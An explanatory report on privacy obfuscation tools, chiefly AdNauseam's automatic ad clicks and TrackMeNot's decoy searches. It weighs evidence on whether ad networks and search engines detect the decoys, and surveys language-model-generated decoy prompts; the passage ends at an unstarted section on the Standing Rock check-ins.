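When a person clicks an ad, the browser builds the advertiser's page, runs its scripts and stores its cookies. AdNauseam receives the page as text and discards it without running the scripts, so that a malicious advertiser can't use the click to attack the user's computer.

This protection also makes the click easier to recognise as false. Howe and Nissenbaum describe an ad network that responds to a click with a short piece of code, which then makes the real request for the advertiser's page. An ordinary browser runs the code, but AdNauseam discards it, so the network doesn't register a click. Even if the network counts the first request, the shoe company sees a visitor who requested a page but none of its pictures. A script that counts visitors on that page would not record the visit.

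Howe and Nissenbaum experimented with opening ads in invisible, isolated tabs, where scripts could run without reaching the rest of the browser. They did not find a version that worked across browsers and protected users well enough, so they left the problem for later. The developers don't appear to have solved it since. The project's explanation, which slazer2au quotes on the discussion site Lemmy, still describes a background request whose response the extension discards. None of the release notes from January 2022 to July 2026 mentions running an advertiser's scripts during a click.

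Discarding the response makes the click safer, but the hidden ad has already loaded by then. *Lessons Learned From 'AdFection' and What To Do Next* (Budington and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, discusses a campaign in which attackers used an ad network to put spyware on journalists' devices without a click. Blocking the request for an ad also blocks anything that would have come with it, and AdNauseam lets many of these requests through. There is no sign that the attack reached AdNauseam users, but a journalist who fears something similar has a good reason to use an ordinary blocker.

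### The click-probability setting

Users can set the chance that AdNauseam clicks each ad it finds, from 0 to 100 percent. Howe and Nissenbaum adapted this setting from TrackMeNot, which lets users choose how often it sends invented searches. They added it so that users could choose between a protest that the ad network notices and false clicks that stay in its data unnoticed.

At a click rate of 100 percent, Howe and Nissenbaum expect the ad network to be more likely to detect the tool and drop the user's clicks. At a lower rate, the false clicks are more likely to stay in the data, but they are a weaker protest. At zero, AdNauseam makes no false clicks and works like any other ad blocker. Howe and Nissenbaum admit that they have no evidence for a simple relation between the click rate and the risk of detection.

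Most of AdNauseam's click settings seem far too high for its clicks to pass as an ordinary person's. Suppose Alice comes across 200 ads a day and an ordinary person clicks one ad in a thousand. At that rate, she would click once every five days. AdNauseam would click 200 times a day at the top setting and 20 times a day at 10 percent, which is still a hundred times the normal rate. The setting would probably have to be well under 1 percent for the clicks to go unnoticed.

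In a review on Mozilla's site (*AdNauseam のレビュー*), Sloccy mentions turning the click frequency down to "the minimum of 10%", hoping that the ad networks will not detect the clicks and will pay some favourite websites for them. AdNauseam's makers wanted to disrupt advertising, but Sloccy is using the extension to try to earn money for those websites.

Howe and Nissenbaum give several reasons why a network might not discard an AdNauseam user's clicks even if it could recognise them. Filtering costs money, and the network can't sell a profile it ignores. It would also have to decide whether to ignore the user for good or keep checking whether they had stopped using the tool. Many companies handle online ads, and each sees only part of what a user does, so one may detect AdNauseam while others don't. These are reasonable guesses, but Howe and Nissenbaum have no data from an ad network to support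 them.

Many AdNauseam users have no real ad clicks for the false ones to hide. If AdNauseam hides all ads from Alice, she can't click one herself, so every ad click from her browser is false. Howe and Nissenbaum accept that false clicks protect an individual only if she has clicked ads before or might do so later. Some users keep ads visible, since hiding them is optional, and the ad network has to separate their real clicks from the false ones.

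### Why click when blocking protects better?

Howe and Nissenbaum expected uBlock Origin to protect individual users better than AdNauseam, which can't work without contacting ad servers, and they found this in their tests. They used an automated browser to visit between 15 and 85 popular websites, depending on the test, first without any extension and then with each of AdNauseam, uBlock Origin, Adblock Plus and EFF's *Privacy Badger*, which identifies trackers by watching connections instead of relying on lists. Each time, they measured how many outside parties the browser contacted, how quickly pages loaded and how much memory the browser used.

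AdNauseam did better than no blocker and Adblock Plus on every measure, but worse than uBlock Origin. Howe and Nissenbaum don't discuss how Privacy Badger compared. They found the result against Adblock Plus surprising, but the tests used default settings, under which Adblock Plus lets through ads it considers acceptable. They also don't say whether AdNauseam was clicking ads during the tests. If it wasn't, the results describe only how well it blocks and leave out the additional outside parties that clicks can bring in.

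Howe and Nissenbaum's main reason for having AdNauseam click ads is that they see privacy as a collective good, an idea they take from the political scientist Priscilla Regan, who compared it to clean air and national defence. A blocker helps only the person who installs it, and many people don't know such tools exist or don't feel able to use them. False clicks are meant to help everyone else too, by making the ad networks' data less reliable and weakening advertisers' trust in them. Howe and Nissenbaum hope this would push the industry towards policies that respect privacy, though they recognise that the industry might just build better filters.

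They also want the protest to be about surveillance. Advertisers generally read ad blocking as a complaint that ads are ugly or annoying, and may respond by making ads more pleasant while still tracking people. AdNauseam interferes with the tracking itself. In Nissenbaum's theory, privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately and doesn't require a person to conceal everything she does, so the extension leaves real clicks visible and surrounds them with false ones.

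An ad network that notices 200 automatic clicks a day from one browser may mistake them for a criminal's bot and never learn that a person is protesting. The protest reaches the industry mostly through publicity, including the attention that followed when Google removed AdNauseam from the Chrome store in January 2017. People can also show their protest to each other, and Howe and Nissenbaum report that users have looked for ways to share their vaults online.

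Any further effect of the clicks depends on whether ad networks record them and whether they change anyone's profile. In 2017 Howe and Nissenbaum had no rigorous way to measure either, and described AdNauseam as perhaps best seen as a proof of concept.

### The Do Not Track exception

By default, AdNauseam doesn't hide, block or click ads on websites that promise to respect Do Not Track requests, which it attaches to everything the browser sends. Browsers had long been able to send these requests, but the promise follows a standard written by the EFF, under which a site publishes a commitment that software can check and that may be legally binding.

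The exception is partly an answer to critics who accuse ad blockers of depriving small websites of income. A site that commits to not tracking visitors can still show ads to AdNauseam users. The commitment also covers the site's advertising partners, who would have to stop tracking visitors there. Howe argues in Princeton CITP's *AdNauseam, Google, and the Myth of the “Acceptable Ad”* that if enough sites made the commitment, advertisers would follow them.

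Howe contrasts this with Acceptable Ads, the programme that lets some ads past Adblock Plus. Large ad networks pay Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, for a place on its list, and the programme's criteria cover how intrusive an ad looks but not whether it tracks people. Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025) found that Adblock Plus users with Acceptable Ads switched on saw 13.6 percent more problematic ads than people with no blocker, which suggests that the programme may not achieve even its own aim.

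The Do Not Track exception is better designed, but it gives websites little reason to change unless many visitors use software that rewards them for doing so. Privacy Badger helps by applying the same exception. AdNauseam had about 69,800 users on Firefox in August 2026, too few to matter to most sites.

### What has changed since 2017

The developers still maintain AdNauseam, and the version of July 2026 uses uBlock Origin 1.72.2, according to Firefox Add-ons' *Ferzjeskiednis fan AdNauseam*. Most updates bring in new uBlock Origin code or fix pages where ads slip through. According to AdNauseam's security notes, it usually runs one or two versions behind uBlock Origin because the developers have to check that each change doesn't break ad collection. Users may therefore wait longer for security fixes, though the developers promise to respond quickly to reported vulnerabilities. Merging the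 code can also cause faults, and in January 2022 the developers had to repair the Do Not Track request after a mistake in an earlier merge.

Users now have more control over where the extension clicks. Since May 2022 they have been able to put a site in "strict" mode, which appears to block its ads outright. A release in May 2026 added a benchmarking system and a feature listed in the release notes as a "clicking exception". The exception may be a response to complaints like the one in Mozilla's *Reviews for AdNauseam*, where a developer tells a user that the team is discussing ways to deal with unwanted ad visits.

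Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026) reported that Chrome 150 would remove the last setting that allowed the full uBlock Origin to run. Until then, people could still install AdNauseam in Chrome by hand, despite its removal from the store. AdNauseam's standard version relies on uBlock Origin's code, so it has presumably stopped working in Chrome too, leaving Firefox as its main browser.

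## Do ad networks count the false clicks, and does the profile change?

In a 2021 test, Google charged for most of the false clicks that AdNauseam made. This shows that Google registered the clicks, but not that they made anyone's profile less accurate, because an ad network could bill for a click without adding it to the user's profile. It could also cancel the charge and still keep the click in the profile.

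### The 2021 test

Lee McGuigan, a media researcher at the University of North Carolina, ran the test with Nissenbaum and wrote it up for MIT Technology Review in January 2021. They used accounts on Google Ads, which charges companies for clicks on their ads, and AdSense, which pays websites that show ads. When Google accepted a false click, it appeared as a cost in the Google Ads account or as income in the AdSense account.

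Google accepted AdNauseam's clicks from the browsers that people operated and from three of the four controlled by Selenium, a browser-scripting tool. The website's account earned about $100. InsideHook's *How to Confuse Google’s Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy* quotes McGuigan's conclusion that AdNauseam works "most of the time" and that Google's defences were "not sensitive" to the kind of clicking AdNauseam's users typically produce.

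Green adds in *Data Noise as Protest* that Google paid the $100 by cheque, which suggests that the clicks passed whatever screening Google does before it pays a website. Green also reports that one automated browser clicked more than 900 ads in seven days, or about 130 a day. Someone who clicks one ad in a thousand would have to see 130,000 ads a day to click that many. If Google accepted this browser's clicks, it wasn't enforcing even a simple daily limit, but it isn't clear whether the browser was one of the three that passed.

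Google evidently counted these clicks, although Howe and Nissenbaum had feared that clicks might not register because AdNauseam never runs the code that a server sends back.

Google disputed the result. Input, a technology magazine, quotes Google spokeswoman Leslie Pitterson as saying that the company filters "the vast majority of this automated fake activity" and that a small experiment doesn't represent its methods. She named AdNauseam as one source of such traffic but, in the remarks Input quotes, gave no figure for it. Her claim and McGuigan's result could both be true, because her claim would cover automated activity of every kind, much of which may be easier to recognise than a click from a real person's browser.

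The test used only a handful of browsers and a test website. It is also nearly six years old, and McGuigan expected Google to find ways around the extension.

### How networks filter clicks

The advertising industry calls clicks and ad views that shouldn't count "invalid traffic". Google's definition covers any click that may artificially raise an advertiser's costs or a website's earnings, and it lists automated clicking tools as an example. AdNauseam's clicks are therefore invalid under this definition, even though its users make no money from them.

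Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a study by a firm that analyses advertising data for large advertisers, describes the two categories of invalid traffic used by the industry's accreditation body. Routine checks can catch general invalid traffic, such as requests from known data centres, crawlers on a standard list and programs that don't identify themselves as a browser. To detect sophisticated invalid traffic, such as automated browsers on dedicated machines and bots that pose as ordinary users, a network has to combine several signals and sometimes have a person investigate.

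Google says it continuously tries to filter both kinds, using identifiers, activity and patterns. It also says on its help page for websites that it combines automated filters with human review and analyses all ad clicks and views.

Alice's false click on a shoe ad would probably pass a routine check, because it comes from her home internet address and a genuine browser with its usual headers. To reject it, a network would have to notice something odd about her behaviour, such as how often she clicks.

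Google can also act against the website that earned money from a suspicious click. For the *Tuzhilin Report*, an independent review of Google's click filtering, Tuzhilin examined internal documents on a system that automatically terminates AdSense accounts. A reader who uses AdNauseam to send money to a favourite site might therefore get that site's account closed.

### What the filters miss

Adalytics tested filtering with traffic that should have been easy to catch. It obtained the records of three web crawlers, which together had visited more than two million websites over more than seven years. The crawlers had harmless purposes such as research and security, and some identified themselves as bots and ran from known data centres.

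Ad companies served bots ads from thousands of brands over at least five years, even though several of these companies had publicly said that they filter out bots before selling an ad. Google's ad server handled millions of these ads, some for bots in Google's own data centres. Log files and invoices that Adalytics had seen in earlier work for advertisers suggested that some advertisers had paid for ads shown to bots that identified themselves as bots.

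The study also gives error rates for Integral Ad Science, a company that sells bot detection. Its software labelled page views as valid human traffic 17 percent of the time for bots that identified themselves as bots, and 77 percent of the time for bots that did not. It sometimes labelled the same page view as both human and automated, and some bots still received ads after the software had recognised them.

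These results concern ads shown, and the crawlers were not built to click on them. Networks may check clicks more carefully, since a click usually costs an advertiser far more than a view. Adalytics also found some websites that consistently showed no ads to one of the declared crawlers, so filtering is possible when a company makes the effort. We can't tell from the study what share of AdNauseam's clicks a network would accept today, but it is a good reason not to accept a company's general assurance about its filters without evidence.

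### What a false click does to an estimate

If an ad network accepts every false click, how much it learns from each one depends on how often people who want the product click on the ad, compared with everyone else.

Take 2,000 people, of whom 200 want running shoes, so the network starts with an estimate of 10 percent for each person. Over a month, 60 percent of those who want shoes click a shoe ad, and so do 5 percent of the others. That makes 120 people who want shoes and 90 who don't. The network can't see who wants shoes, but it can work out that 120 of the 210 clickers do, so one click raises its estimate from 10 to 57 percent. In general,

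$$P(\text{wants shoes}\mid\text{click})=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b},$$

where $p$ is the starting estimate, $a$ is the share of interested people with a click on record, and $b$ is the same share for everyone else. Here $p$ is 0.1, $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.05.

Now all 2,000 people install AdNauseam. They exempt their search engine from it, so they still see ads there and click them as before. On other sites the extension clicks every ad, and shoe ads on those sites reach half of all users, whatever their interests. Of the 80 interested people who hadn't clicked, 40 get a false click on record, which brings the number of interested people with a click to 160. Half of the 1,710 uninterested people who hadn't clicked also get one, which brings the number of uninterested people with a click to 945. A click now raises the estimate only to 14 percent.

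Ads don't reach people at random, though. If Alice reads running magazines, the network is more likely to show her shoe ads, and the extension then clicks them. Suppose shoe ads reach 90 percent of the people who want shoes and 30 percent of the others:

| Situation | Clickers who want shoes (of 200) | Clickers who don't (of 1,800) | Estimate after a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 120 | 90 | 57% |
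| Extension, ads reach half of everyone | 160 | 945 | 14% |
| Extension, ads reach 90% and 30% | 192 | 603 | 24% |

The false clicks in the last row hide the user's interests less well because the network chooses ads based on what it has already inferred about her, and clicking whatever it shows repeats those inferences.

The 24 percent estimate is for someone who sees only the click, such as a shoe company. The network also knows that the ads reached 180 people who want shoes and 540 who don't, so before any click it could estimate a 25 percent chance that any one of them wants shoes. If it knows that the extension clicks everything, it learns nothing more from a click on one of these ads, and the estimate stays at 25 percent.

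All of this assumes that the network accounts for the extension. If it doesn't know that Alice runs AdNauseam, it treats her false click as real and estimates a 57 percent chance that she is interested in running shoes. It makes similar estimates for car insurance, cat food and anything else advertised to her. Her profile then contains many interests she doesn't have alongside her real ones, and the network can't easily tell them apart.

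Nobody outside an ad network knows how much weight it gives to clicks compared with page visits, searches or purchases. If clicks count for little, even a large number of false ones would barely change the profile.

### Measuring the change from outside

McGuigan's test didn't address any of this, because the accounts recorded money and not interests. Google has a page that lists the interests it has inferred about a user, but checking it before and after installing AdNauseam could mislead, and Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) showed why in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*.

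AdFisher is a tool that runs controlled experiments with simulated users, each an automated Firefox browser. In one experiment, some browsers visited websites about substance abuse while the rest waited. All the browsers then collected the ads that Google showed on a news site. AdFisher trained a classifier on part of this data to guess which group a browser belonged to, then tested it on the rest. The classifier succeeded because only the browsers that had visited the substance abuse sites received ads for a rehabilitation company. Yet Google's settings page showed no difference between the groups.

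Editing the settings page did change the ads. Datta and colleagues had all the browsers visit a dating site, then removed the dating interest from one group's settings, and dating ads disappeared from that group's top ads. But the page didn't list everything that affected the ads, so a study of AdNauseam would have to examine the ads as well as the page.

A similar experiment could test AdNauseam with four groups of browsers. Two groups would visit running websites and two would not. Within each of these pairs, one group would have AdNauseam click every ad, and the other would have the extension installed with clicking set to zero, so that both blocked the same trackers. The researchers would then switch the extension off, collect ads on a news site, and train a classifier to tell the runners from the non-runners, once for the groups with clicks and once for those without.

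The clicks would have hidden the interest if they cut the classifier's accuracy from 90 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. If accuracy stayed at 90 percent, they would have failed, even if the clicking browsers received plenty of new ads for other things. A change in the ads therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the clicks had worked. AdNauseam's vault, which stores the ads a user receives, can't settle the matter for the same reason, and it has no comparison group.

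Such an experiment is hard to run because ads change from day to day and the simulated users affect one another, so AdFisher compares only browsers that run at the same time. A network may also filter out automated browsers, as Google apparently did with one of McGuigan's four, and a false click might then fail because of the browser rather than the extension. Including browsers that people use would help but would be much more expensive. Datta and colleagues also point out that such experiments can show that an effect exists but can't prove that there is none, and that they can't separate Google's choices from its advertisers'.

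### Google's removal of AdNauseam

Google's ban on the AdNauseam extension does not prove that the false clicks hurt the company. In January 2017, when AdNauseam had about 60,000 users, Google removed it from the Chrome Web Store, where most of them had found it. Google also stopped people from installing or updating it by hand, and users lost access to the ads they had collected.

When the developers asked why, Google replied that an extension "should have a single purpose that is clear to users". In its only later email, Google said that one extension should not both block and hide ads. In Princeton CITP's *#FreeAdNauseam*, Howe answers that nearly all ad blockers do both, including uBlock Origin and Adblock Plus, which Google still allowed. By mid-February the developers had heard nothing for a month, although Google had told the website Consumerist that it was helping them resubmit the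 extension.

Google told the magazine Fast Company that the clicking was not the reason for the ban. Howe suspected that Google really objected to AdNauseam's support for the EFF's Do Not Track standard, though he admits this is speculation. Google's stated reason is hard to believe, but the ban is poor evidence that the clicks worked, because an advertising company has good reason to remove a tool that clicks ads automatically, whether or not its filters catch the clicks. Automated clicking would also have been an easier reason to defend than the one Google gave.

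### Where AdNauseam runs in 2026

In a collection of comments published by EFF (2021), Howe and Nissenbaum describe the ban on AdNauseam as an early warning and say that Manifest V3, Google's new format for extensions, would cut people off from many more privacy tools. The older format, Manifest V2, lets an extension examine each request with its own code before the browser sends it. Under Manifest V3, a blocker generally has to give the browser a list of rules in advance.

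In October 2025, AdNauseam's release notes, copied in *github dhowe/AdNauseam v3.26.0*, still explained how to update it by hand in Chrome and related browsers. Chrome 150 presumably ended manual updates in Chrome in mid-2026. The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin* reported that Chrome 151 would remove the remaining settings for old-format extensions about four weeks later.

Other browsers built on Chrome's code have different plans for the old extension format. Edge had begun to disable uBlock Origin by June 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and Microsoft (2026) published a post in August about moving Edge's extensions to the new format. Opera plans to support the old format for as long as that is technically reasonable, though its store will eventually accept only the new one. Neowin (2026) describes Brave, and perhaps Vivaldi, as the most committed of these browsers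 to the old format, and adds that Firefox supports both formats.

| Browser | AdNauseam's reach |
|---|---|
| Firefox, including Android | 71,044 users about a month after the update of July 2026 |
| Opera | 237,124 downloads in total |
| Edge | More than 10,000 users, on a listing last updated in February 2025 |
| Chrome | Not in the store since 2017 |

The Firefox, Opera and Edge counts come from Mozilla, Opera and the Edge store respectively. The Opera number can't be added to the others because it counts downloads, not current users. AdNauseam's July update reached the Opera and Firefox stores within a day of each other, so the developers evidently still support both.

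AdNauseam therefore has only slightly more users on Firefox than it had in total when Google banned it. Green puts Chrome's share of the world's browser use at about 65 percent, so most people who want to try the extension would have to switch browsers first.

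## Can a tracker tell decoys from real behaviour?

Trackers can often tell fake searches from real ones, but researchers have studied fake ad clicks much less closely. In 2010 two researchers used free, general-purpose software to identify about half of people's real searches among decoys generated by TrackMeNot, with almost no decoys misclassified as real.

Researchers can study searches because AOL published a sample of about 21 million real ones in 2006, made by 650,000 users over three months. Decoys are also harder to disguise in search than in advertising. Howe and Nissenbaum point out that a single search engine sees a person's earlier searches, the results they click and the timing of both, whereas no one company sees everything a person does with ads.

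### How TrackMeNot makes a search

Once installed, TrackMeNot fills a list with phrases from news feeds and popular searches and immediately sends one. It then sends others at randomly varied intervals based on the rate the user has chosen. Sometimes it cuts the phrase to its longest word, puts it in quotation marks or adds a word to exclude. In "burst mode" it sends several related searches in quick succession, dropping words at random, to imitate a person rephrasing a question.

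TrackMeNot replaces random entries in its list of search terms with words from search results, including results from the user's own searches. Each copy therefore develops its own list, which drifts towards the subjects its user searches for. Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) also describe "live header maps", which copy the details the user's browser normally sends, such as its version and operating system. The extension sometimes clicks on a result, avoiding ads, and ignores the page that comes back.

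If Alice often searches for knee injuries, the drift will make some of her decoys about knee injuries too. These are harder to recognise as fake, but the search engine still learns that she is interested in knees. Peddinti and Saxena read the extension's source code for their 2010 paper, *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, and concluded that the extension could at best hide which searches she typed, not her areas of interest. It also can't hide a name or phone number in a real search.

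The EFF called TrackMeNot "wholly ineffective" at its stated purpose when it came out. The developers had dealt with most of the early criticisms by 2010, so Peddinti and Saxena tested a much improved version.

### Separating real searches from fake ones

Few people who care about search privacy would let researchers record their searches, so Peddinti and Saxena replayed old ones. They chose 60 people from the AOL data who differed in how often, when and what they searched. For each person, they set up a browser with TrackMeNot and a second extension that sent the person's May 2006 searches to Google over a month. This gave them 60 streams of real and decoy searches, and they knew which searches were real.

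The researchers trained several standard classifiers on real searches and decoys. The real searches were the person's own from March and April, which a search engine would already have when the person installed TrackMeNot. The 42,334 decoys came from a separate copy of the extension, which the researchers ran for a week. A search engine could also run its own copy, just as a face recognition company can run a cloaking tool on its own photos. In the main test, the classifiers used only the words in each search.

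On average, 48.88 percent of the real searches were correctly identified, and 0.02 percent of the decoys were mistaken for real ones. The share of real searches identified ranged from under 10 percent for some people to 100 percent for others.

The average depends heavily on ten people, five who searched only at weekends and five who searched on both weekdays and weekends. In both groups, the best classifiers found more than 99.9 percent of the real searches and mistook 0.08 percent of the decoys for real ones. Without these ten people, the average is about 39 percent. Peddinti and Saxena attribute the result for the weekend-only group to timing, since any weekday search must be a decoy, but their final classifiers didn't use dates.

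The results also depended heavily on the classifier. Naive Bayes, a simple standard method, found 23 percent of the real searches in the weekend group and 1 percent in the other, and mistook more than half of the decoys in each group for real searches. The average of 48.88 percent uses the best result from several classifiers, so a search engine that chose a weaker classifier would do worse.

The researchers also trained the classifiers on another person's history, but those classifiers found none of the user's real searches. Software that sorted the searches without labelled examples failed too, putting real and fake ones in the same group. The attack therefore needs both the tool's output and the user's own search history.

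Sending more decoys didn't help hide the real searches. Peddinti and Saxena simulated one person at five decoy rates, up to ten a minute, and their most consistent classifier found 56.25 percent of the real searches at every rate. It judged each search by its words, so extra decoys made little difference.

The real searches dated from 2006, but the decoys came from news published several years later, so names and events could make the decoys easier to identify. Peddinti and Saxena considered this unimportant because few searches depend on the date. Their experiment also made detection harder than it might be for a search engine, which may have years of history and can build a better classifier. They used only two months of history and classifiers with default settings.

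### Why finding half the searches is enough

Suppose Alice makes 200 real searches in a month and TrackMeNot makes 10,000 decoy searches. A classifier that called every search a decoy would be right 98 percent of the time but would find none of Alice's real searches. The tracker's success depends on which subjects remain after the classifier removes the supposed decoys.

In the invented counts below, the strict classifier finds half of the real searches and mistakes 0.02 percent of the decoys for real ones. The loose classifier finds 95 percent but mistakes 10 percent of the decoys for real searches.

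| Subject | Real searches | Decoys | Strict classifier keeps | Loose classifier keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 100 | 500 | 50 | 145 |
| Knee pain | 60 | 100 | 30 | 67 |
| Debt | 40 | 400 | 20 | 78 |
| Celebrities | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 500 |
| Politics | 0 | 4,000 | 1 | 400 |

The strict classifier misses 100 of Alice's real searches, half of the total, but the searches it keeps still reflect her interests accurately. About half concern running, 29 percent knee pain and 20 percent debt, nearly the same shares as in her real searches. A repeated interest is much harder to hide than a single search. If Alice searches for a subject six times and the classifier misses each search independently with a probability of one half, it misses all six only once in 64 cases.

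Celebrities and politics make up three quarters of what the loose classifier keeps, but the search engine can correct for this by running TrackMeNot itself to learn the usual mix of decoys. It can expect about 50 decoys on running to get through, 10 on knee pain, 40 on debt, 500 on celebrities and 400 on politics. Subtracting these leaves 95, 57, 38, 0 and 0, which is again close to the true counts. The subtraction would be less accurate in practice, because chance affects the counts and each copy of TrackMeNot develops its own list.

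### What gives a decoy away

Peddinti and Saxena's final classifiers used only the wording of searches to tell real ones from decoys. A person might type "why does my knee click", while a decoy taken from a news feed might read "senate budget vote". In a test on two people's searches, classifiers that used only the words found at least 82 percent of the real searches, while those that used only the date and time found at most 14 percent.

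Timing may still give decoys away. The classifiers received the raw date and time, but not the gap since the last search or whether the person was using the computer. Fake searches at four in the morning would stand out if Alice always sleeps then. TrackMeNot 2.0 later addressed this by copying the user's daily and weekly rhythm and searching only while the browser is active.

Real interests also recur. A reader of Schneier's *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool* (2019) gave the example of someone who clicks on one random lawnmower ad and twenty mountain bike ads. Another reader pointed out that a tool could click on ads for English courses just as often, but that the person would eventually buy a bike and never a course. Schneier, a security expert, is generally sceptical of obfuscation for the similar reason that random noise does little to hide a signal. He allows that obfuscation "might be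 enough" against companies that watch people for profit.

The search engine's records from before the installation may be the hardest clue to remove. If Alice has searched for running shoes for three years and her opera searches begin on the day she installs TrackMeNot, the opera searches are probably fake. Someone who installs the tool on a new account is better off if the search engine can't link that account to the old one.

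TrackMeNot takes new phrases from the results page, so a search engine could also try to identify decoys by putting a rare word there and waiting for the browser to search for it. Peddinti and Saxena left out such attacks and considered only a search engine that analyses what it receives.

### Assumptions about the tracker

The designers of decoy tools often assume that the tracker won't study the tool or will interpret the data as the designers do. In the doctoral thesis *Chaff-based profile obfuscation*, Balsa (2019) examines several search tools and finds flaws of this kind.

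The developers of TrackMeNot 2.0 tested it with a general program for detecting search bots, which didn't recognise the decoys. They also found that a search engine had added the decoys' subjects to the profile it showed the user. Balsa objects that neither test used a tracker that was trying to beat TrackMeNot. The detection program had no information about how TrackMeNot behaves, and the second result shows only that the company hadn't filtered out the decoys.

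Version 2.0 also has a weakness that such a tracker could exploit. In one mode, it hides each real subject by searching for a decoy subject at the same rate. If Alice searches for running 50 times a month and gardening 10 times, the tool might add 50 searches on chess and 10 on opera. A tracker that knows the method can pair the subjects by their matching counts and infer that one in each pair is real. Guessing at random would identify the real one half the time, and Alice's history will usually show which it is.

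Another design, plausibly deniable search, sends several decoys with each real search. According to *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025), the decoys should have similar traits to the real search but unrelated subjects, so that any of the searches could be the real one. In Balsa's example, the real searches are for Justin Bieber, Toy Story and Disneyland. The tool files them under music, cartoons and amusement parks, and hides them with decoys on history, physics and cars. A tracker with a category for children's entertainment would see that the real searches belong together while the decoys have nothing in common.

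PRAW is meant to hide a person's interests from the internet provider by visiting extra web pages. Its designers measure privacy by how different the visible profile is from the real one, using a similarity score where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means nothing in common. With two decoy visits for each real one the similarity is about 0.17, and with ten it is 0.07. But a large difference offers little protection if the provider can predict its size, which it can do by estimating the number of decoys. For example, if profiles were positions on a line, Alice's visible profile were at 10 and the tool were known to shift profiles by 4, her real profile would have to be at 6 or 14. If most people were near 6, the provider could reasonably guess that she was too.

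As with AdNauseam's clicks, a high rate of decoys makes a search tool easy to notice. A low rate attracts less attention, but real searches then make up a large share of the total.

According to Houssiau in *Web Privacy*, Balsa and colleagues concluded in an earlier review that all the tools they evaluated were flawed and could reveal sensitive information. Some developers have replied that they wanted to protest against mass data collection more than to protect users robustly. Protest is a reasonable aim, but someone hiding a medical condition needs to know about it before relying on such a tool. TrackMeNot's developers say on its website that it amplifies users' discontent, but also that it makes accurate profiles significantly harder to build.

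### Measuring how well decoys hide

A tool that defeats one attack may fail against another, so Balsa separates measures of the tool from measures of how well a particular tracker performs.

Deniability is the probability that a certain search was a decoy, given everything the tracker has seen. In slightly simplified notation,

$$N=\frac{\sum_{r\in R'}P(q\mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r\in R}P(q\mid r)\,P(r)}.$$

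The full stream of searches is $q$, and $R$ contains every set of real searches that could have produced it. $R'$ contains only the sets without the search that Alice wants to deny. For each set $r$, $P(r)$ is how likely the tracker thought it was before seeing $q$, and $P(q\mid r)$ is how likely the tool was to turn $r$ into $q$.

Suppose the tracker sees searches for "knee brace" and "opera tickets" from Alice and knows that exactly one is real. If the tool was equally likely to make up either search and the tracker knows nothing about Alice, the chance that "knee brace" is the decoy is 50 percent. If her history makes a real search for knee braces nine times as likely as one for opera, the chance falls to $0.1/(0.9+0.1)$, or 10 percent, even though the decoy itself is perfect. The tool's habits can also help the tracker. If the tracker has no history for Alice but the tool makes up opera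 searches four times as often as medical ones, the chance is 20 percent.

Mutual information measures how much the stream tells the tracker about real searches on average:

$$I(R;Q)=H(R)-H(R\mid Q).$$

Here $R$ is the real searches and $Q$ is the visible stream. $H(R)$ is the tracker's uncertainty about the real searches, in bits, before it sees the stream, and $H(R\mid Q)$ is its uncertainty afterwards. Eight equally likely possibilities amount to 3 bits of uncertainty. If the stream narrows them down to two, 1 bit remains and the tool has leaked 2 bits. A perfect tool would leak none. Leakage is an average, so it can be low even when a few people are badly exposed, and Peddinti and Saxena's results varied greatly from person to person.

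Expected estimation error measures the average distance between the tracker's guess and the real profile. It is easier to interpret, but it depends on the attack, so a weak attack makes a poor tool look good. The other two measures require a model of what people search for, which is very hard to build because the number of possible searches is practically unlimited.

### Decoys written by language models

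Language models can write decoys that read like a person's own questions, which makes the decoys much harder to identify by their wording. Researchers have mostly applied this to prompts sent to AI systems.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) studies AI agents that run on the user's computer and visit websites to answer a question. Someone watching the network can infer the question, and traits of the person asking it, from the sites the agent visits. The paper tested a defence inspired by TrackMeNot, which wrote decoy questions on the same subject but with a different purpose or point of view. It could also estimate the user's traits and invent a persona with different ones, such as another religion or ideology. The agent worked on the real and decoy questions at the same time and returned only the answer to the real one. One decoy per question reduced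 the leak but did not stop it.

Other designs aim to confuse the AI company itself. *ConfusionPrompt* (2024) mixes each genuine part of a prompt with generated decoys, rejecting unsuitable ones until the group meets a privacy requirement. The user knows which parts are genuine and discards the other answers. *SharedRequest* (2026) starts from a simpler method that keeps the general request and changes the private details. If Alice asks what a 45-year-old nurse with diabetes should eat, the decoys might ask about a 30-year-old driver with asthma. Unlike TrackMeNot's decoys, which cost users almost nothing, each of these needs its own answer, so sending ten prompts instead of one costs about ten times as much. The researchers therefore look for a cheaper method.

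Believable details help only if they fit what the company already knows. If Alice mentioned her diabetes last month, the asthmatic driver is an obvious decoy. Her writing style may also identify her. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) finds a substantial risk that AI companies can re-identify people from the text of their prompts, even when a service passes the prompts on without names. A company that can link a prompt to its writer could use the same signs to pick the real prompt out from among the decoys.

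Language models might also help the tracker, but the evidence so far is weak. In the same study, the researchers used language models to re-rank the possible matches between prompts and people. This cost more than their other methods and gave no better results. The researchers still expect the models' reasoning to be useful for more complex analysis.

A decoy that acts on web pages as well as writing text gives the tracker more to examine. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), researchers used a script on web pages to record what AI agents did there, and trained a classifier to identify which of 14 leading models was controlling the agent. It scored up to 96 percent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The paper also cites work that distinguishes AI agents from human visitors. An agent that browsed for opera tickets on Alice's behalf might therefore type convincing searches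 and still give itself away by how it used the page. AdNauseam avoids this test because it never runs the page's scripts, but a visitor who runs no scripts is also suspicious.

The tracker still has the advantage. Language models make a single decoy much more convincing, which may help someone with no history hide one question. To hide a lasting interest from a company that has tracked her for years, Alice needs decoys that fit her past, recur for months and lead to believable actions, and each one takes time or money.

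## Did the Standing Rock check-ins confuse the police?

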